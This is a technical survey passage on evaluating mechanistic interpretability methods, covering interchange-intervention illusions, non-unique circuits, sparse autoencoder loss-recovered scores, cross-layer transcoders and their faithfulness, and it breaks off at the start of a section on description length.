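In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good explanation can also fail this check. Everyone accepts the $h_3$ direction in the three-unit network as correct, but when Wu and colleagues remove the part of it that the next layer ignores, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

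That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to widen the gap, but doing so returns the output to 5. The direction through the dormant unit also gives 5 after the same rescaling, so the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

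The two sides also disagree about what the IOI results show. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because it changed only 4% of the answers in a model that gets over 90% right. They warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the difference is gone but the model still picks that name. This objection is weak for IOI, where the model already strongly prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

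Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test by producing the source's answer, so passing is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

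### When a part does more than the whole

The MLP rows of the table contain a simpler warning sign. Swapping one direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while swapping the whole activation, which includes that direction, removed none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. In the three-unit network, the sum is exact:

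$$\underbrace{+4}_{h_3} \;\; \underbrace{+\,4}_{(1,1,0)/\sqrt2} \;\; \underbrace{-\,4}_{(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2} \; = \; +4$$

DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select directions whose effect is opposed by other parts of the state, which it leaves out of the swap. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged movie reviews, swapping along a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than exceed it, and most of the excess disappeared. The result held across fourteen models. Inside the networks, swapping along ordinary DAS directions had effects even in places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. The excess may not show up in IIA, which counts a changed answer once no matter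 how far the logits moved.

By this standard, training inflated the effect even in Makelov and colleagues' successful example, though far less. Their residual-stream direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while the whole stream removed only 123.6%. A direction found without DAS also supports a position signal there. It is the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention, computed from the model's gradients without any training on swaps, and it removed 111.5%.

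*Parasite Features* (2026) extends the worry to features that have nothing to do with the behavior. Changing the gender of a sentence's subject should not affect whether an English verb is singular or plural. But if a network contains a neuron that plays no causal role, a linear alignment map can combine it with unrelated directions so that swapping "gender" changes the verb.

### Maps that can match almost anything

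All of these failures involve straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them, and in principle $\tau$ could begin with any reversible transformation of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on this transformation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

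- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has groups of neurons that can stand for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real runs, which are the ones researchers use. Roughly, it holds because each input can be recovered from its hidden state, so an unrestricted map can compute which inputs a swap has combined and output a hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm would give. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

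The theorem doesn't establish that such a map can be learned from data, so they tried to learn one. Their algorithm for IOI has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the alignment map was a reversible neural network. With up to eight layers in the map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout the training of the largest model, although that model couldn't do the task until about step 3,000. Models with random weights reached 100% IIA at every size. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

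The nonlinear maps did not always work. On the task of comparing two pairs, they reached over 80% for one algorithm on an untrained network, but stayed near 50% for another even on a trained network. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small. For IOI, the maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. A map that has found a real variable for name order shouldn't depend on particular names, so testing on new names is useful, and much harder to pass than a test on sentences held back at random.

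With linear maps, by contrast, IIA rose along with the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. But allowing only linear maps would exclude the nonlinear codes that some networks use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a layered, "onion"-like form, though it reports no known nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

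### Counting the explanations that pass

In tiny networks, researchers can count the competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its possible explanations in two ways.

Starting from circuits, they found 85 that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its inputs and activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two and found 159 ways to place them in the network with an IIA of 100%.

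As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. No network had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

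These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat. The circuit test requires only the right answers under what amounts to zero ablation and doesn't check for missing backups or idle parts. In the max(A, B) network, {A} and {B} would each count as a perfect circuit, although neither meets the completeness criterion. Many labels are also less incompatible than they look. For example, OR and AND can both be partial descriptions of a neuron that adds two bits. The neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it computes OR if the cutoff is below 1 and AND if the cutoff is above 1.

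The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed the stricter causal test and involve two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparser explanations did not single one out, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Enumerating every circuit in a language model is impossible, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether it keeps finding the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the edge-removal method ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to output D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. Three searches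 per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, but edges found in only one band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, so the internal representations were interchangeable. Comparing only the circuits' edges can easily give the false impression that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*.

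Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits too. The likely reason is that some edges are redundant, as with OR gates, so small differences in the data determine which edge the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods sample from a class of equally valid subgraphs. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

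A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. But for the copying task, the transfer test could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and the study did not look for specialization at particular token positions or within components.

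### Stating an explanation up to equivalence

If many circuits carry out the same mechanism, it makes sense to treat them as one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper's method applies this criterion to two networks without requiring knowledge of either network's algorithm.

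The method creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether the first network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, and repeats the comparison starting from the second network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should win about half the time. With $s$ wins in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

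$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

which is 1 when the variants win half of the comparisons and 0 when they win all of them.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implement six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier work had also found different circuits in the two families. One weakness is that the variants for IOI depend on a published circuit. If that circuit omits something important, as evidence suggests the GPT-2 circuit does, altering the components assumed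 to be unimportant may change the algorithm.

Some differences between explanations are harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over when rewriting the network in other coordinates loses no information. If two explanations agree about every intervention, the second is no evidence against the first, and an honest statement of either would cover both. Even incompatible theories can coexist in science. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

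An accurate explanation of redundant circuits lists the alternatives. In the max(A, B) network, either A or B is enough to produce the behavior, and a description of only one of them would leave that out.

Non-uniqueness is a serious objection when competing explanations disagree about something nobody has tested. A network that sorts a list and one that counts its members give the same answers, but they should respond differently when a researcher swaps their intermediate results. If both explanations have passed every test so far, there is little evidence for one over the other, and calling them equivalent would hide the untested difference between them.

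Méloux and colleagues observe that the dispute over dormant pathways is partly about what an explanation is for, since a direction that reliably changes a model's output is useful for control whether or not the model normally uses it. Showing that the model itself uses the direction to compute its answer requires separate evidence, such as a finding that intervening on the direction has no larger effect than intervening on the whole activation.

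## Replacement models: loss recovered and whether the mechanism is the same

Interchange interventions keep the network's own parts and change only the values they hold. A replacement model replaces some of those parts with learned features. Researchers check the substitution by measuring how well the network still performs. A good result means that the features are enough to maintain performance, but they may work differently from the original parts.

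### Loss recovered by a sparse autoencoder

The simplest version uses one sparse autoencoder at one layer. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces that layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the reconstruction lacks something that the later layers need, the loss goes up. The score compares this "spliced" loss with the loss after ablating the activation completely:

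$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline, as it does in causal scrubbing's version of the formula. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.35. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10, the autoencoder recovers 6.65 out of 7, or 95%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 5, the same autoencoder recovers 1.65 out of 2, or 82.5%.

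Zero ablation inflates the score because it damages the model so much. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input they never saw in training. A loss of 10 is nearly as bad as assigning equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.8. On that scale, even a much weaker language model with a loss of 4.0 would recover 86% of the loss.

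Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran into this problem with an autoencoder of 16 million features, which they trained on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure. They preferred to ask how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. If $L(C)$ is the loss that a model reaches with training compute $C$, the alternative score is

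$$\frac{C'}{C_{\text{original}}} \quad \text{where} \quad L(C') = L_{\text{spliced}}$$

GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two scores can differ this much because, when the loss is already low, reducing it slightly further takes much more training compute. Suppose that every tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 0.35. The spliced model, with a loss of 3.35, then corresponds to a model trained with 10% of the original's compute. An autoencoder that brought the loss down to 3.1 would correspond to only 52%, although its zero-ablation score would be 98.6%.

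Compute-equivalent loss is harder to measure because it requires training a series of smaller models to find how loss depends on compute. A score of 10% doesn't mean that the features explain 10% of what GPT-4 can do. Loss is an average over text, and the spliced model may fail on quite different text than a smaller model with the same loss would. The autoencoder also replaces the activation at only one layer, so all the earlier computation runs as usual. At best, the score shows that the features capture what the model has computed by that layer, and it gives no evidence of how the model computed it.

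An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large one could give practically every activation its own feature and switch on only that feature. Its features would then amount to a list of the activations. The lookup table that passes causal scrubbing has the same defect. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the features mean anything.

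### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried something more ambitious at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once, using a cross-layer transcoder. Its features are not tied to a single MLP layer, as an ordinary transcoder's are. Each one reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

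$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty for active features, so only a few are active at a time. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

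The 18-layer replacement model, which uses features in place of the MLPs, had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Barez and colleagues still quote this figure in their 2026 survey, but the prompts were hard, because the test set included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in an early layer also feed into every later layer, so a single bad reconstruction can make the final prediction wrong.

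Match rates on other prompts can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a narrow set of tasks. A match rate like this also needs a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture what changed when further training turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Without any learned features, the ordinary model agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to predict. With the transcoders, agreement rose to between 86.4% and 90.8%, depending on how many features were active.

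### A local model that matches by construction

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is not much use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to, and how strongly) and the scaling factors in its normalization steps.
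2. They run the features on the same activations, with the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the features' reconstruction, as a constant.

The local model now matches the original exactly on this prompt, but the match is no evidence for the explanation. It would be exact even if the transcoder had no features, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

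The local model provides a graph that people can trace. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Because the researchers froze the attention patterns and the normalization, these effects are linear, and the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter to features that promote "DAG".

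### The replacement and completeness scores

The error terms have no incoming edges and no meaning that anyone can read, so an explanation is weak if most of the influence on the answer starts there. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, for which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$. The first step turns effects into shares, ignoring their signs:

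$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and adding up paths of every length gives the total influence:

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

If $t$ is the output logit, the *replacement score* is the share of its influence that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens without starting from an error term:

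$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The *completeness score* gives partial credit. For each feature, and for the output, it takes the share $f_v$ of direct input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output (with a weight of 1 for the output itself):

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

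This is a third meaning of "completeness", unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion and to the damage done by removing a circuit.

Suppose every node in a simple chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error term. The completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a chain with two links, and 0.41 for a chain with four.

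One published example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", shows how the scores differ. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness barely changes, at 0.78, but replacement falls to 0.37. A likely reason is that the paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 links with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one, whose features can skip layers.

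Both scores apply to the full graph, which is usually too big to read. When Ameisen and colleagues prune it, they count the deleted nodes as errors. For another acronym, their default pruning reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. They chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their paper because these deliberately leave out dull but necessary features, such as the ones that detect a math problem.

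Ignoring signs creates another weakness. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one feature, −10 from another and +1 from an error term. The first two cancel, so the entire net input comes from the error term. But the error term makes up only 1 of the 21 units of absolute influence, so the feature counts as 95% explained.

### Scores from 2026

Later transcoders have scored higher, although differences in models, prompts and numbers of active features make the figures hard to compare.

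| Replacement | Model and prompts | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, new method | Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B-Base, same prompts | 0.589 | 0.897 |

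Zhuo and colleagues fix the total number of active features per token at 360, but the split among layers is learned during training. Their reconstruction leaves 27.1% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU. The JumpReLU version had the second-best replacement score of the four they tested, ahead of two versions with better reconstructions. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452, which give influence more paths around the error terms. A higher replacement score can therefore come from having more active features, even when the reconstruction is less accurate.

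Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report even higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. They also tried training a transcoder to maximize its replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Like others, they instead trained to reduce reconstruction error, hoping that this would also raise the score.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue that much of this work mixes up reconstruction and replacement. *Reconstruction* is how closely the features reproduce each MLP's output when they receive the original model's activations. *Replacement* is whether the model still makes the same predictions when the substitutes run on their own, as measured by KL divergence and the rate of matching top tokens. Despite its name, the replacement score belongs with reconstruction,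 because it is computed on the local model, where the error terms correct every mistake before it can spread.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the MLPs' own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons for each token and passing the result through a learned linear map. The pruned neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than the transcoders did, but kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained to keep KL divergence low and the ready-made transcoders got no such extra tuning. Even so, reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to which replacement behaves more like the original.

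### Attention and other gaps

A graph could score 1.0 on both measures and still leave out the main part of the mechanism, because neither score covers the attention patterns. The local model copies these patterns from the original run, so its graph includes the information that attention heads move between tokens, but not why a head attended to a particular token.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". This is induction, but their attribution graph doesn't show how the model found the word. It has direct edges from the first "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, but leaves out the step that matches the second "Aunt" with the first. They acknowledge that older methods for small attention-only models explained this better.

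Graphs for multiple-choice questions fail in the same way. The model answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

By default, the graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show that the model answered because the "can't answer" features were off. To find them, the researchers had to compare this question with one about the fictitious "Michael Batkin".

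The error terms at least make some failures obvious. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

### A transcoder that memorizes what the network computes

A transcoder can reproduce every output it trained on through a computation that the network doesn't perform. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of that model. It applies to the original network only if the replacement has the same mechanism, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call *mechanistic faithfulness*.

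*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem of mismatched mechanisms to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and several different descriptions can be valid. Transcoders instead describe a step of computation, so a transcoder can match the original model's result on every training example while computing it differently.

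Olah's demonstration uses a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number are enough, where ReLU turns negative values into zero:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, in which each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, a transcoder learns almost exactly these features. Then Olah makes 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learns an additional feature of the form

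$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and produces the correct output, $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$. For an input with a single 1, the feature stays off. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shift a little, so they no longer respond to $p$. The transcoder has memorized the repeated point, although the network processes it like any other input.

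The penalty on active features makes memorizing worthwhile, because handling $p$ the normal way takes three active features and the memorized version takes one. Olah finds that the effect requires both a repeated data point and pressure to use few features, and that its strength depends on the product of the two.

The outputs at $p$ are the same either way, so the reconstruction error can't reveal the difference. A small change to the input can. If the third number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns $(1, 1, 0.9)$. The memorized feature's activation drops to 0.9, and it returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, captures this. For the first three numbers at $p$, it is

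$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore adds a training penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, $\|J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorized feature but left the ordinary features slightly distorted.

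Matching the Jacobian is only a partial remedy. A transcoder can get around this by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which changes its Jacobian while hardly affecting the sparsity penalty. Olah also thinks that an exact match would be the wrong goal for a real model. Real neurons each seem to help represent many features, so the true Jacobian contains small effects from features unrelated to the current input, and a clean explanation should leave those out.

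### Jacobians of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to transcoders for real language models. They measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues had done in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. This similarity is 1 if the two Jacobians are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3.

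Nearly all of this agreement came from features whose input and output weights closely matched those of a single neuron. Those features alone also reached 0.3. The remaining features, which are the reason for training a transcoder, reached about 0.05 by themselves.

The remaining features were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron copies.

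The other features can still be meaningful despite these results. Transcoders had a feature that fired on the right phrase for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, while single neurons almost never did. By Olah's argument, the ideal similarity is also below 1, though it is unclear how far below. But on this evidence, many transcoder features may respond to a recognizable concept without the MLP computing anything the way the feature does.

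Another check is to run the model with a mix of original and replacement layers. If the first replacement layer outputs 1 too much and the second subtracts 1 to compensate, replacing both gives the right answer, but replacing only one gives an error of 1. *Transcoder Adapters* tests for this by swapping in various subsets of the replacement layers. Without one term in the training objective, the internal activations still closely matched the original model's, but the mixed models' predictions were much worse. With that term, their predictions steadily approached the original's as more original layers were used, which suggests that each replacement layer does the job of the layer it replaces instead of relying on later ones to correct its errors.

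### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Cross-layer transcoders have a further way of being wrong, since their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates it on a hand-built network with four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false. The network decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

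$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The other three work the same way, so each pair that differs contributes a single 1. The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network needs both steps because the second layer receives only the first layer's output.

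A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them recognized the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In the resulting graph, the inputs lead directly to the answer, and the comparison of each pair plays no part in producing it. Ordinary per-layer transcoders can't bypass the second layer in this way, and they recovered both steps.

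None of the scores above would detect the mistake. The reconstruction is perfect, so all the error terms are zero, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. The substitute is right on every possible input, but it would respond differently from the original network to an intervention. If a researcher erases the first layer's outputs in the original network, $i$ becomes 0 and the answer is always "false". The transcoder's graph predicts no change, because in the graph the answer doesn't depend on those outputs.

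Here too the sparsity penalty encourages the error. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, a feature with activation $a_i$ adds $\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$ to the penalty, where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the combined length of all the vectors it writes to different layers. If $c$ and the activation are both 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer adds 0.76. Writing another such vector to a second layer increases the combined length to $\sqrt 2$ and the feature's penalty to 0.89, an increase of 0.13. A separate feature in the second layer would have added another 0.76, so the total penalty is much lower when the early feature produces the later layer's output as well.

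Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used about the same number in every layer. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, the last layer had fewer than one active feature per token on average, so features from earlier layers had to supply much of its output. However, that transcoder used the most features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, so the bias towards early layers doesn't fully explain how active features are distributed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two other models that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron.

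The choice of transcoder can change a researcher's explanation of a model. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software license, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs appear to combine with more specific ones for words like "sell". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features and looks like pure memorization. Suppressing the verb features changed the model's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. These results favor the per-layer account, but the dispute over dormant pathways showed that an intervention can work even if the model doesn't normally use that route. Nobody knows the true mechanism here, so the per-layer transcoders may have introduced a step that the model doesn't use.

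### Perturbation tests on the original model

The best available check is to intervene on the original model and see whether it changes as the graph predicts. For example, when researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, the original model named Sacramento as the state capital. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* grants that this test is partly independent. Although the features come from the transcoder, the original model produces the answer, and there would be no reason to expect that answer to change as predicted if the transcoder had misrepresented the model's computation.

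Some predictions can be quite specific. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

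They also tested the 18-layer model more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned, so features with strong links in the graph usually had strong effects.

Another test compared how the same small change spread through the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with that cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at this stage the size is probably about right and the direction somewhat off. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Several layers later, the size of the effect could be very wrong, perhaps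 because the local model keeps the normalization factors fixed. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, which is evidence against using reconstruction error as the main measure of progress.

The successful interventions in the case studies are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature well below zero before the output changed. The test also nearly guarantees a feature's direct effect on the next feature, as they acknowledge, because it sets the MLP outputs across the chosen range of layers to values computed from the transcoder. Only the knock-on effects beyond that direct effect are a real test.

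This test can appear to confirm a flattened circuit that is wrong. Suppose a researcher suppressed one of the "true" features in the Boolean network over both layers. The test would overwrite the second layer's output directly, so the answer would change to "false" and the nonexistent one-step link would seem confirmed. Suppressing the feature in the first layer alone would expose the error. The transcoder predicts that the answer would stay "true", because the feature also writes directly to the second layer's output, but the real second layer would recompute its output from the altered first layer, and the answer would change to "false".

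## Description length and surprise accounting

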